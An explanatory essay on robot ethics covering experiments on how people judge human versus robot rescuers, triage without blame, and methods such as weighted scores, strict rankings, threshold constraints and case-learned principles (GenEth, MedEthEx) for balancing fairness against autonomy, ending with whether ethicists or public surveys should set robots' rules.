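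Two experiments at a Helsinki library tested whether the robot's appearance or its mind mattered. The first, with 186 people, included an android that could think independently and a floating drone that only followed its programming. Participants approved less of saving the boaters when the android did it than when the drone or a human did. The second, with 266 people, swapped the two robots' minds. Participants preferred both robots to save the fisherman, by 0.99 points for the drone and 1.36 for the android. Either a human-like body or a human-like mind therefore seems enough to make people stricter, although the groups were small.

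To test whether participants resented the boaters for being rich, the researchers told 446 people about a single boater of either high or low social status. Participants approved of saving the fisherman 0.43 points more when the boater had high status, but the boater's guilt affected their approval far more than his status did. With one life on each side, they judged humans and robots similarly.

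The website survey asked only about a robot. When the boaters were drunk, visitors rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman at 6.32 out of 7 on average, and of saving the boaters at 2.94. When a motor fault had caused the crash, the averages were 4.93 and 5.10. Visitors therefore favoured the fisherman by more than three points when the boaters were to blame, but only slightly favoured saving the extra life when everyone was innocent. Anyone could answer the survey, and the drunken version always came first, which may have influenced answers to the other one. Visitors also disagreed with each other, and about 13% called saving the drunk boaters "very acceptable".

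The last three experiments separated the effect of guilt from the effect of the number of people in danger. In two of them, either the fisherman or the boaters were drunk. In the third, everyone was drunk or nobody was. Participants judged both possible rescue decisions, made by either a human or an android. The table shows how many points less acceptable they found a decision when the android made it.

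| Decision | Participants | Android's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one drunk fisherman, leaves two sober boaters | 912 English speakers | 0.69 |
| Saves one drunk fisherman, leaves two sober boaters | 811 Czech speakers | 0.76 |
| Saves two drunk boaters, leaves one sober fisherman | 912 English speakers | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Saves two drunk boaters, leaves one sober fisherman | 811 Czech speakers | 0.40 |
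| Saves one fisherman when guilt is equal | 915 English speakers | 0.49 |
| Saves two boaters when guilt is equal | 915 English speakers | 0.05 (not significant) |

When only one side was to blame, participants wanted the lifeguard, whether human or android, to save the innocent. When guilt was equal, they instead wanted the lifeguard to save the two boaters, even if everyone had been drinking. Sundvall and colleagues infer that people mainly wanted to protect the innocent. If they had wanted to punish drunkenness, they should have preferred saving one drunk person to saving two.

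The android lost the most approval when it saved one drunk person and left two sober people, which is the worse choice whether one counts lives or considers who was at fault. But the first experiment's striking result, that the android was penalized for saving two drunk boaters, did not reappear among the English speakers. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept either choice from human lifeguards. That fits the early experiments but not the later ones, perhaps because participants who judged both rescues could compare them directly.

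When the researchers pooled their experiments, they found that people judged robots more harshly than humans for saving the guilty (by 0.29 standard deviations), but found no detectable difference for saving the innocent. In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Sundvall suggests that people may see a human's poor decision as understandable and a robot's as a programming error. People may also be more lenient towards a human lifeguard because she risks her own life. The experiments did not test either explanation.

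### Sacrificing one person to save many

Earlier research had suggested that people want robots to save the larger number of people. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people, using a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed humans considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed robots almost equally for both.

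The two designs differ in several ways:

- The trolley's extra victim is safe until somebody diverts the trolley, whereas everyone in the boating case is already drowning. A lifeguard who leaves the fisherman fails to save him but does not kill him.
- One of the trolley options is to do nothing. People may dislike a robot that stands idle, whatever they think about numbers, because it seems to have no purpose. Both lifeguards act.
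- The trolley saves four people at the cost of one, while the lifeguard saves at most two.
- Nobody on the tracks is to blame for the danger.

Sundvall and colleagues cannot say which of these matters most. But in their experiment where the victims were equally guilty, participants were stricter with a robot than with a human when it saved fewer people, as in Malle's work. So the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. People seem to want robots to save more lives when the victims are equally innocent, and to save the innocent when only some victims are at fault.

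Researchers still disagree about how far people's standards for robots differ from their standards for humans. Komatsu and colleagues found in 2021 that judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether a human or a robot made the choice, although American and Japanese participants blamed robots more for doing nothing. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021), which Malle himself co-wrote, describes the norms as generally similar and the blame as sometimes different. In a 2016 trolley experiment by Malle's group, people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, and blamed only a mechanical-looking robot more for failing to make the sacrifice.

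### What approval ratings can show

Bonnefon argues in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* that lists of principles are often not enough, because machines need quantitative guidance when principles conflict. He concludes that researchers must find out what people want. A fire service could learn from the boating studies, for example, that people would be outraged if a robot considered only the number of lives saved and so rescued two drunks and let their victim drown.

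The ratings do not show that the outrage would be justified. Participants also approved more of leaving the boater to drown when he had high status, and no designer should put that preference into a robot. They were judging a decision in a story rather than choosing a policy to live under. Someone who condemns the boaters might feel differently if her son had been a passenger. Taurek's argument from prior agreement would also favour saving the pair, though sober fishermen, like his islanders in the south, could reply that they already know which side they would be on.

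### Triage without blame

Medicine goes against the public's preference. The World Medical Association says doctors should choose between patients solely on medical status, which rules out considering blame, though the rule doesn't mention it. A paramedic who follows the rule treats a drunk driver before the family he hit if the driver's injuries are more urgent.

There are good reasons for this. A court can punish the driver later, after hearing evidence, and it would almost never sentence him to death. Patients who could lose their place by admitting they had been drinking would also have a reason to lie to medics who need to know. These reasons don't fully answer the fisherman, because no court can give him his life back. The better defence of the rule is that rescuers are bad at establishing fault and have no time to try.

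Sundvall's participants read a story that said who was guilty. A robot on the shore might see a motorboat swerve but be unable to tell whether the driver was drunk or the throttle had jammed. In the survey, that difference changed the rating for saving the boaters from 2.94 to 5.10. Slurred speech would not be reliable evidence of drunkenness once the boaters were in the water, because cold can slur a sober person's speech. Even medical status is hard to judge quickly. Karadag and Hakan report that health professionals' triage decisions varied greatly in tabletop exercises.

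The robot would also have to know who was steering. If one of the pair was a blameless passenger, each boat held one innocent person. Even a rule that put innocence strictly first would then rank the two boats equally, and the driver's life would be a reason to save the pair.

A simple calculation shows how much certainty the robot would need. Let *p* be the probability that both boaters are guilty, and let *w* be the weight of a guilty person's claim when an innocent person's counts as 1. If all three have the same odds of survival, the robot should choose the fisherman only when:

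2(1 − *p*(1 − *w*)) < 1, which means *p*(1 − *w*) > ½

If a guilty person's claim counts a quarter as much as an innocent person's, the robot must be more than 67% sure that both are guilty. If it counts half as much or more, even certainty is not enough.

Using fault only to break ties makes weak evidence more dangerous, even though it seems safer. If a robot can save only one of two people and has equal odds of saving either, a 5% suspicion that one was at fault would be enough to decide who drowns. A tie-breaking rule therefore needs a minimum standard of proof, and the robot should choose at random when the evidence falls short of it. A robot that watched one man push another off a pier and then fall in himself might meet that standard, and few people would object if it threw its only lifebelt to the man who was pushed.

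The case of the man on the roof is less clear than it looks. The robot recorded his refusal, but it has no such recording of people who hid upstairs when it knocked, or who promised to follow and never did. If the robot held his refusal against him, he would lose his place in the rescue order because he answered honestly. Once people learned this, they would have a reason to stop telling robots what they had decided, and robots could not respect decisions they didn't know about.

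## Ways of combining fairness and autonomy in one decision

A robot's rule for ranking people's claims can conflict with its rule for respecting their choices, even if each rule is good on its own. Designers have four main methods for settling such conflicts. They can give fairness and autonomy numerical weights, rank one strictly above the other, treat one as a constraint that yields only when enough is at stake, or have a program learn a principle from cases that ethicists have judged.

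One case can test all four. After an earthquake, a man's robot is treating his moderate leg wound when it detects two neighbours trapped next door. They need help more than he does, but he orders the robot to stay. Suppose its designers score each option from −2 to +2 on each value.

| Option | Respect for his autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with him | +1 | −2 |
| Leave for the neighbours | −1 | +2 |

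### Numerical weights

The robot can multiply each score by the weight of its value and add the results. If autonomy has weight *A* and fairness has weight *F*, staying scores *A* − 2*F* and leaving scores −*A* + 2*F*. The robot should therefore leave when *F* is more than half of *A*. It would go next door if its designer thought fairness mattered 60% as much as autonomy, but would stay with the man if the designer chose 40%.

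This is less precise than it looks. If the designers had scored fairness as −1 and +1, the robot would leave only when fairness mattered more than autonomy. "Half as much" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how unfair an act must be to score −2.

Weights make it easy to consider a compromise. Suppose the robot could spend two minutes bandaging the leg before leaving. That might score 0 for autonomy, because the man gets part of what he wanted, and +1 for fairness, because the neighbours wait a little longer. The total is *F*, which beats staying if *F* is more than a third of *A* and beats leaving at once if *F* is less than *A*. The designers who disagreed about 40% and 60% would both choose this option.

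The usual objection to weights is that enough small benefits can outweigh anything, as Hooker and Kim argued with their example of 10,000 beneficiaries. Numbers should sometimes count, since twenty trapped neighbours would surely be a better reason to leave than two. But the weights are faulty if they let the robot drag a man out of his home so that a thousand people get their water a minute sooner.

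*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program that judged actions only by adding up pleasure and displeasure, following Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, from −2 to 2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and summed the results over everyone affected. In such a program, the wounded man's order counts only to the extent that ignoring it would upset him. Anderson and colleagues looked for a richer theory because most ethicists think that adding up pleasure can wrongly justify violating people's rights.

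### Strict ranking

Under a strict ranking, the lower value matters only if the options tie on the higher one, so nobody has to decide how much autonomy a given amount of fairness is worth. The robot stays with the man if autonomy ranks first and leaves if fairness does.

A strict ranking lets the smallest difference on the higher value outweigh any difference on the lower one, a problem it shares with maximin. If autonomy ranked higher, the robot would stay to hold the man's torch even while the whole street burned. A strict ranking would also never choose the bandage, because staying is better for autonomy and leaving at once is better for fairness.

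Designers might try to soften the ranking by keeping fairness first but treating a one-point difference in fairness as a tie, which autonomy then breaks. Suppose the robot also has the option of treating the leg fully before leaving, which scores +1 for autonomy and 0 for fairness. The robot now prefers the bandage to leaving at once, and full treatment to the bandage, because each pair differs by only one point on fairness. But it prefers leaving at once to full treatment, because those differ by two points. These preferences form a cycle, so the robot has no best option.

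A strict ranking works better when one value is much less important than the other. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that ranked a human's safety above its own. For each possible action, it scored the danger to each party from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a human is walking towards a hole. If the robot stands still or turns left, it is safe (0) but the human falls in (10). If it turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed (4 for both). The robot considers its own safety only if all its actions leave the human equally safe, so here it turns right.

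In trials with a second small robot playing the human, the rescuer headed it off in every run.

### Two victims and no tie-breaker

Ranking humans above robots doesn't help a robot choose between two humans. Winfield's group tested this case by sending two stand-ins for humans towards the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that in 33 runs the rescuer saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. These counts match the published paper's figures of 58% for saving at least one and 9% for saving both.

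The rescuer had enough time to save one stand-in. It failed because it repeated its calculations every half second, so it would set off towards one, then turn towards the other and reach neither. When it succeeded, small differences in position or timing had often led it to detect one stand-in's danger first. Winfield saw the same wavering in the later trials with humanoid robots, and called the robot "pathologically indecisive".

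Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethics should determine it, not engineering. That is reasonable for choosing whom to save, but making the robot stick to its choice is an engineering problem. If the robot had chosen again at random every half second, it would have wavered just as badly as it did without a rule. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then carry on without hesitating.

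A robot that did this would probably have saved at least one stand-in every time, for a total of at least 33 of the 66, while the real robot saved 22. A coin toss would also have given each stand-in at least an even chance of being saved, so in this case the same rule would be fair and save more lives.

A robot that uses weights can waver in the same way. If the wounded man's bleeding speeds up and slows down, his robot might turn back halfway to the neighbours, then turn round again. It could avoid this by changing course only when the other option has become better by a clear margin. The size of that margin is partly a question of fairness, because a wide one favours whomever the robot happened to choose first.

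### Constraints with a threshold

A constraint removes options before the robot compares the rest. The minimum shares in the factory robot's algorithm work this way, since the robot seeks the best output only after securing everybody's minimum. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a planner that applies moral constraints by rewriting the planning problem so that only permissible plans remain. One of its principles, do-no-harm, rules out any plan that produces a harm. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever is impermissible because it kills the one person on the side track, no matter how many people it would save. Doing nothing is permissible because the robot's plan did not produce the danger to the five people on the main track.

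The paper proves that every plan the rewritten problem allows satisfies the chosen principle, and that if it allows no plan, the original problem had no permissible plan either. A weighted sum lacks this guarantee, because a large enough benefit can always outweigh a violation.

The do-no-harm rule does little to decide whether the robot should stay with the wounded man. The robot may stay because it did not trap his neighbours, and it may apparently leave because it did not wound him. But if it is pressing on the wound, letting go will make the leg bleed, and the planner could count that as a harm the robot causes. The robot would then have to tie a bandage before leaving.

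A constraint against disobeying the man would keep the robot beside him. Few people would want that constraint to hold whatever happened next door, so designers might add a threshold of expected deaths prevented, above which it no longer applies. Suppose each of the two neighbours has a 60% chance of dying without the robot's help and would certainly survive with it. Leaving the man would then prevent 1.2 expected deaths, so the robot would go if the threshold were one and stay if it were two.

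If only deaths and serious injuries count towards the threshold, small benefits, such as preventing slight delays to water deliveries, can never add up to justify force. The robot should compare the whole rescue with the threshold, not each trip. Suppose the threshold is one expected death and the neighbours are in separate houses, so that each trip prevents only 0.6 expected deaths. A robot that considered one trip at a time would go to neither neighbour, although it would have gone if they had been in the same room, where a single trip would prevent 1.2.

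Errors near a threshold can also have serious consequences. Under a weighted rule, the robot switches between options when they are almost equally good, so a slight mistake at that point matters little by the designers' own standards. Under a threshold rule, it may switch when one option is much better than the other. With a threshold of one expected death, the robot would ignore 0.99 expected deaths but act to prevent 1.01, and its estimates are unlikely to be that precise.

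### Principles learned from cases

Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, took their moral theory from W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties and must use intuition when these conflict. Anderson and colleagues objected that relying on intuition lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a program to work out the balance between duties from cases on which ethicists agreed, rather than choose weights or rankings by hand.

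*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name, which predates capable language models and needed a person to describe every case in numbers. An ethicist enters two possible actions, says which is better and lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature creates a duty to minimise or maximise it. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

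The worked example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. In one case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same on avoiding collisions. Taking control scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the scores for leaving the driver alone are subtracted from those for taking control, giving +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy. The table gives all six cases.

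| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
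| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

"Harm" here means preventing harm to people, so a positive number is good. GenEth learns from these differences by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples:

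1. It starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other.
2. It reverses each case by swapping the two actions, which gives it an example of a wrong answer.
3. It raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects all the wrong answers.
4. If this also makes the principle reject a right answer, it adds another clause to let that answer back in. An action needs to satisfy only one clause.

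After the first case, the principle requires only that an action be no more than 1 point worse for autonomy. After all six, it has five clauses. An action is preferable to the alternative if it is:

- at least 1 point better on staying in the lane;
- at least 1 point better on avoiding collisions;
- at least 1 point better on preventing harm;
- at least 1 point better on speed, and no more than 1 point worse on harm; or
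- no more than 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

The program also catches inconsistent verdicts. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The ethicist wanted the robot to notify an overseer if a patient wouldn't respond at all, but not if a patient turned down a medicine of small benefit. Both cases had the same scores, so the program prompted the user to resolve the contradiction, and the user added a duty to maximise interaction.

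This is useful because people who judge two similar cases differently have to say what the difference is. But the difference they name may not be a good one. Someone who wanted the robot to favour rich patients could remove the contradiction just as well by entering wealth as a feature.

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can explain a decision by showing how the two options compared on each feature and citing the principle. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause of the principle can be traced to the cases behind it. A driver who asks why the car took over could therefore be told that the car treated her like the driver in case 2, which is more informative than a weighted total.

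### How well GenEth did

Anderson and Anderson tested the program on 28 dilemmas in four domains: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered the same questions and agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%). A majority of them agreed with it on every dilemma. The most disputed domain was refused treatment, where a health worker must either accept the patient's decision or try again to change their mind.

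This result is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with all 28 answers. The other four agreed in 95 of their 112 judgments (85%), compared with about half expected from guessing between two actions. The program had also trained on 17 of the 28 dilemmas. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the trainer's verdicts, but only the remaining 11 tested whether the principles extend to new cases. The test also doesn't establish whether agreement among ethicists is the right standard.

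The driving principle has a more basic fault, which is that it can make each of two actions preferable to the other. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control scores 2 points higher on staying in the lane, so it is preferable under the lane clause. But leaving the driver alone scores 2 points higher on preventing harm, so it is preferable under the harm clause.

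*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) includes the same driving principle and proposes that a robot use such principles to sort its possible actions and perform the best one. If the principle ranks each of two actions above the other, a program cannot sort them, and its choice might depend on which one it compared first. That would be a bad way to decide whether to steer towards a child.

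The scales in the six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differences, and 12,995 of them (71%) produce the same contradiction, with each action preferable to the other. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, but the case of the swerving driver shows that some would. The last clause is especially loose, since it allows an action that is 1 point worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm at once. The earlier version of the paper noted, in a simpler example, that a minimum of −1 allows ties and should be raised to 1.

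More cases would help. If an ethicist entered the case of the swerving driver, GenEth would have to tighten the lane clause. But someone would first have to think of that case, or have a computer check every combination in advance, which it could do quickly.

Ordinary weights also fit the six driving cases. If collisions, autonomy and speed each have a weight of 1, and lane and harm each have a weight of 2, the better action wins every time, by between 2 and 7 points. The same weights give a clear answer about the child. Taking control gains 4 points for the lane but loses 4 for harm and 2 for autonomy, so the car should not take control. Anderson and Anderson say they proved in earlier work that weights are insufficient, but nothing in the driving cases supports this.

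### The medical case against weights

The evidence from medicine is better. Anderson and colleagues describe MedEthEx, a 2006 program that advised health workers whether to accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learned from four of 18 possible cases, and two of those four are enough to show a problem with using weights.

In one case, a patient with long-standing religious objections to medicine refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the health worker should accept his decision. In the other case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and the health worker should try again to change his mind. The table shows the difference between the better action and the alternative on each duty.

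| Patient | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses chemotherapy because he denies his cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Let *A* be the weight of autonomy and *W* the combined weight of the two duties about welfare. The verdict on the religious patient requires 3*A* > 4*W*, and the verdict on the cancer patient requires *W* > *A*. Together these imply 3*A* > 4*A*, which is true only if autonomy has a negative weight, so no sensible weights fit both verdicts.

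That conclusion depends on the scale, though. MedEthEx gives 2 points for honouring a fully autonomous refusal and 1 point for honouring a doubtful one. If honouring a fully autonomous refusal earned 4 points, weights of 5, 5 and 9 would fit all four training cases. So the cases rule out weights on this scale, but a designer could still use weights by deciding that fully autonomous choices deserve far more credit than doubtful ones.

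MedEthEx produced much the same result by a different method. Under one clause of its principle, accepting a refusal is preferable whenever this is at least 3 points better for autonomy, however much harm follows. Only a fully autonomous refusal scores that much, so the program in effect learned a constraint against overriding such refusals. When a refusal may not be fully autonomous, the program recommends trying again to change the patient's mind if the patient would otherwise suffer any preventable harm or miss a large benefit.

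Neither MedEthEx nor the driving principle includes fairness. Anderson and colleagues wanted to add justice to MedEthEx, partly to find out how far bioethicists would agree about it. Later, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method in a simulated robot and a real one. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* names seven duties weighed by a principle of this kind:

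- honouring commitments
- staying ready for work
- minimising harm
- doing good
- avoiding a lack of interaction
- respecting autonomy
- preventing immobility

None of these duties concerns fairness between people, although a robot in a care home has to divide its time among many residents. In a 2015 scenario by Anderson and Anderson, a robot called EthEl fetches a book for one resident, alerts a nurse for another and lets a third postpone his medicine. A resident who kept requesting small errands could take up much of EthEl's day without EthEl violating any of these duties.

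The designers could still run the wounded man's case through GenEth. If ethicists agreed that the robot should leave, the differences would be −2 for autonomy and +4 for fairness. From this case alone, the program would learn to prefer any action that is no more than 3 points less fair than the alternative. That rule is far too permissive, and the designers would need many more cases to tighten it. If the ethicists disagreed, Anderson and Anderson would say that a machine should not make the decision. But the robot is already kneeling beside the man, so staying there would also be a decision.

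### Whether the man's order is a protected choice

All four methods assume that leaving the man violates his autonomy. This is doubtful, because he is demanding scarce help, not refusing to be touched.

Owning the robot strengthens his position somewhat. Taurek's David could keep the drug he owned, but he would have died without it. A man with a moderate wound would give up much less, so his ownership is a weaker reason for keeping the robot. If the designers conclude that the order is only a request, they should score both options 0 for autonomy. The fairness scores already include the claim to help that his wound gives him.

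| Method | If his order is a protected choice | If it is only a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Leave if fairness counts more than half as much as autonomy | Leave |
| Strict ranking | Stay if autonomy comes first, leave if fairness does | Leave |
| Constraint with a threshold | Stay unless the neighbours' danger exceeds the threshold | Leave |
| Principle learned from cases | Depends on the ethicists' verdicts | Leave |

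On the second reading, the choice of method makes no difference. Under a strict ranking with autonomy first, for example, the options tie on autonomy, so fairness decides. Even GenEth would reject a verdict in favour of staying, because it checks that the preferred action does better on at least one duty.

The methods would disagree again if the man were lying across the only doorway and refused to let the robot move him. That decision would concern his own body, so it would have a much better claim to protection than the original order. Designers should therefore probably spend less time choosing between weights and constraints, and more time working out which decisions belong to the person making them. None of the methods can settle that question. GenEth might at least expose it, since an ethicist who judged the doorway case and the original order differently would have to enter something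 that distinguishes them.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers would object to any weighing of fairness against autonomy because they consider the two incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Suppose a designer can't say whether the robot should leave at once or bandage the leg first. If she thought the two options were exactly equal, learning that the bandage would take ten seconds less should make her prefer bandaging first. If she still can't say, she does not regard the options as equal, and no single pair of weights describes her view.

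A robot can compare fairness and autonomy in some cases. Two people under a collapsed wall clearly take priority over a man with a splinter. The difficult cases are those where neither option is clearly better, because a program with fixed weights will still produce an answer and give no sign that it is arbitrary.

One remedy is to use a range of weights and see which options are best somewhere in that range. Suppose the designers decide that the man's order deserves some respect, and that fairness counts between 0.4 and 2 times as much as autonomy. Staying is best only if fairness counts less than a third as much as autonomy, so the robot can rule it out. Within the range, bandaging first is best if fairness counts less than autonomy, and leaving at once is best if it counts more. Either way the robot should go next door, so the designers don't need the exact ratio to decide that.

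The remaining choice is whether the robot should spend two minutes bandaging the man's leg before it goes. The weights don't favor either option, so the robot could follow the man's stated wish, toss a coin, or ask a person if one is available. His wish is a better tie-breaker than a coin, so the robot should bandage his leg and then go.

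## Whose moral judgement a robot should follow

A designer who lets fairness count between 0.4 and 2 times as much as autonomy needs a reason for choosing those numbers. She could ask ethicists or survey the public. She could also leave the decision to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, since such models already plan some robots' actions.

### Ethicists

Anderson and Anderson want ethicists to supply the principles, but they say machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They don't expect this to rule out many decisions, because they think people agree more easily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another.

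The limit suits a machine that can wait. If ethicists can't agree whether a robot should tell a patient's daughter about a missed pill, the robot can usually keep quiet until somebody decides. But waiting is also a decision, both at the river and beside the wounded man. At the river, hardly any ethicist would recommend it, because both Spooner and Sarah would drown. Anderson and Anderson seem committed to this objection themselves, because their view implies that staying on the bank is an ethical decision. They hold that even a machine's choice to stay awake instead of sleeping has an ethical side, since it uses energy and shortens the machine's life.

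They could reply that people who disagree about the best option may still agree about the worst. Taurek would toss a coin and Persad and colleagues would probably save Spooner, but none of them would leave both people in the water. So ethicists can rule out some options, but somebody else would still have to choose between saving Spooner and tossing a coin.

It is also unclear how many ethicists must agree before a robot may act. In GenEth's test, all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, so requiring unanimity would have stopped it from acting in the other 11. Anderson and Anderson count a majority as a consensus, which lets the program act in all 28 but also lets three ethicists outvote two. Unanimity would be even rarer on a larger panel. For example, a panel that included Taurek would never unanimously agree to save fifty people instead of one.

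The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, and Anderson and Anderson think machines are less likely to work in that domain because it is so sensitive. But a care robot can't avoid refusals, since a patient may turn down a pill or a bath any day.

### The public

A survey can produce a rule even when the respondents disagree. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that had to choose which of two patients would get the only ventilator. Both patients had virtually no chance of surviving without it. Each participant judged ten pairs of patients. A computer gave each patient a random combination of eight features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected a patient's chance of being chosen.

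| Feature | Effect on the chance of getting the ventilator (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival, compared with 20% | +29.9 |
| Aged 75, compared with 25 | −28.3 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Has a disability | −1 (not significant) |
| Already on a ventilator | None |

The last result is surprising because German lawyers and doctors have argued for years about taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The public may not care who already has the ventilator. But respondents may also have missed that choosing the other patient meant disconnecting the one already using it, since that patient's ventilator use was only one line in a list of eight features.

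Participants then rated eight procedures from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Giving priority to the best prognosis scored highest at 5.0, followed by youngest first (4.4) and sickest first (4.2). First come, first served scored 3.3 and a lottery 2.4. Keßler and Krumpal conclude that people's choices generally match the procedures they consider fair.

Participants' ratings of the rules matched their choices between patients only loosely in places, so a robot programmed to follow the ratings would behave differently from one programmed to follow the choices. They rated both "best prognosis first" and "sickest first" as fair, although the two rules often pick different patients. Those who approved of "sickest first" favoured patients with an 80% chance of survival only 7.9 points less than other participants did. Participants also gave a fairly good rating (3.8) to a rule favouring patients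 who would have a better quality of life. That rule would often count against disabled people, yet disability barely affected their choices.

The low rating for lotteries is also easy to misread, because participants were rating a procedure that ignored every difference between patients. When they could choose a lottery for a particular pair, they did so 20.3% of the time, and 61.6% of them did so at least once. This fits the common view that lotteries are for close cases.

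The eight features did not include what the patient wanted, so the study is evidence about fair allocation but not about how the public would weigh a patient's refusal.

The care-robot survey that Laakasuo and colleagues cite did ask about refusals, in an attempt to find rules that nearly everyone accepts. Its 223 American respondents read about Annie, who refuses a medicine that would prevent an illness. For each of eight illnesses, from trivial to severe, they marked which of 12 responses they would allow a robot. At least three-quarters of them agreed on about half of the combinations of illness and response. The researchers derived five rules, among them that the robot should always repeat its request and never restrain Annie. If the illness is severe, the robot should also record her decision and inform her doctor or someone she trusts.

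Respondents disagreed about how far the robot could restrict Annie's freedom when the illness was severe, which is where a designer most needs guidance. Under another rule, the robot must always act if Annie would otherwise have an episode of acute schizophrenia. But in the story the episode hasn't happened yet, so she may be fully competent when she refuses. Respondents may have reacted to her diagnosis rather than her state of mind.

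Public opinion also depends on whom a designer asks. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare. Keßler and Krumpal cite this work as evidence that preferences in moral dilemmas vary considerably between cultures, and they warn that their own Western sample may not represent other regions. The Moral Machine is now mainly of historical interest, but the question it raised still applies to later surveys. A company that sells one robot in forty countries has to decide whether the robot should follow a single majority view everywhere or the majority view in each country.

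### From a majority to a rule

Even a perfect survey reports only what people prefer. To get from there to what a robot should do, a designer needs an argument, perhaps this one:

1. A fire service's robot belongs to the public, and so does the help it gives.
2. Informed people disagree about how to share that help, and no expert has the authority to settle the matter for everyone else.
3. When people need a common rule and disagree about it, the fair way to choose is to count everyone's view equally.
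4. Most people want to give priority to patients who are young or have a good chance of survival.
5. The robot should therefore give them priority.

Counting every view equally means counting prejudiced ones. Participants in the lifeguard experiments approved more of leaving a boater to drown if he had high status, and Keßler and Krumpal's participants were slightly less willing to save overweight patients. Designers should discard such preferences, but the robot's choices will then depend partly on the designers' own judgement about which preferences are acceptable, and they need to defend that judgement.

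The claim about what most people want rests on answers to hypothetical questions. Participants were told each patient's exact chance of survival, information no robot has. Keßler and Krumpal accept that people might decide differently in a real emergency. Choosing between strangers also differs from choosing a rule to live under, since someone who picks the 25-year-old in every pair might still vote against a rule that gives her own mother the lowest priority.

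Following the majority's judgement can disadvantage people in the minority. The participants, whose average age was 35.6, were much less likely to give the ventilator to a 75-year-old than to a 25-year-old. A more representative sample would be an improvement, but older people would still be a minority and could expect to be outvoted most of the time.

The objection is stronger when a majority votes on someone's own treatment. The argument for following the majority is that the robot's help belongs to everyone, and that doesn't apply to a patient's body. Even if 90% of the public thought that a woman who refuses blood on religious grounds should receive it, the robot would have no more right to give it to her. But the public may reasonably decide how long the robot tries to persuade her while other people wait, because that time is shared.

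The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin offered a different way to justify a disputed rule. Writing in the late 1990s about American health insurers, which have to refuse some treatments, they argued that people who disagree about principles can still accept a decision if it comes from a fair procedure. Their standard, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

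- The decision and the reasons for it are public.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- People can appeal, and the decision-makers revise the rule when they hear better arguments or evidence.
- Somebody enforces the first three conditions.

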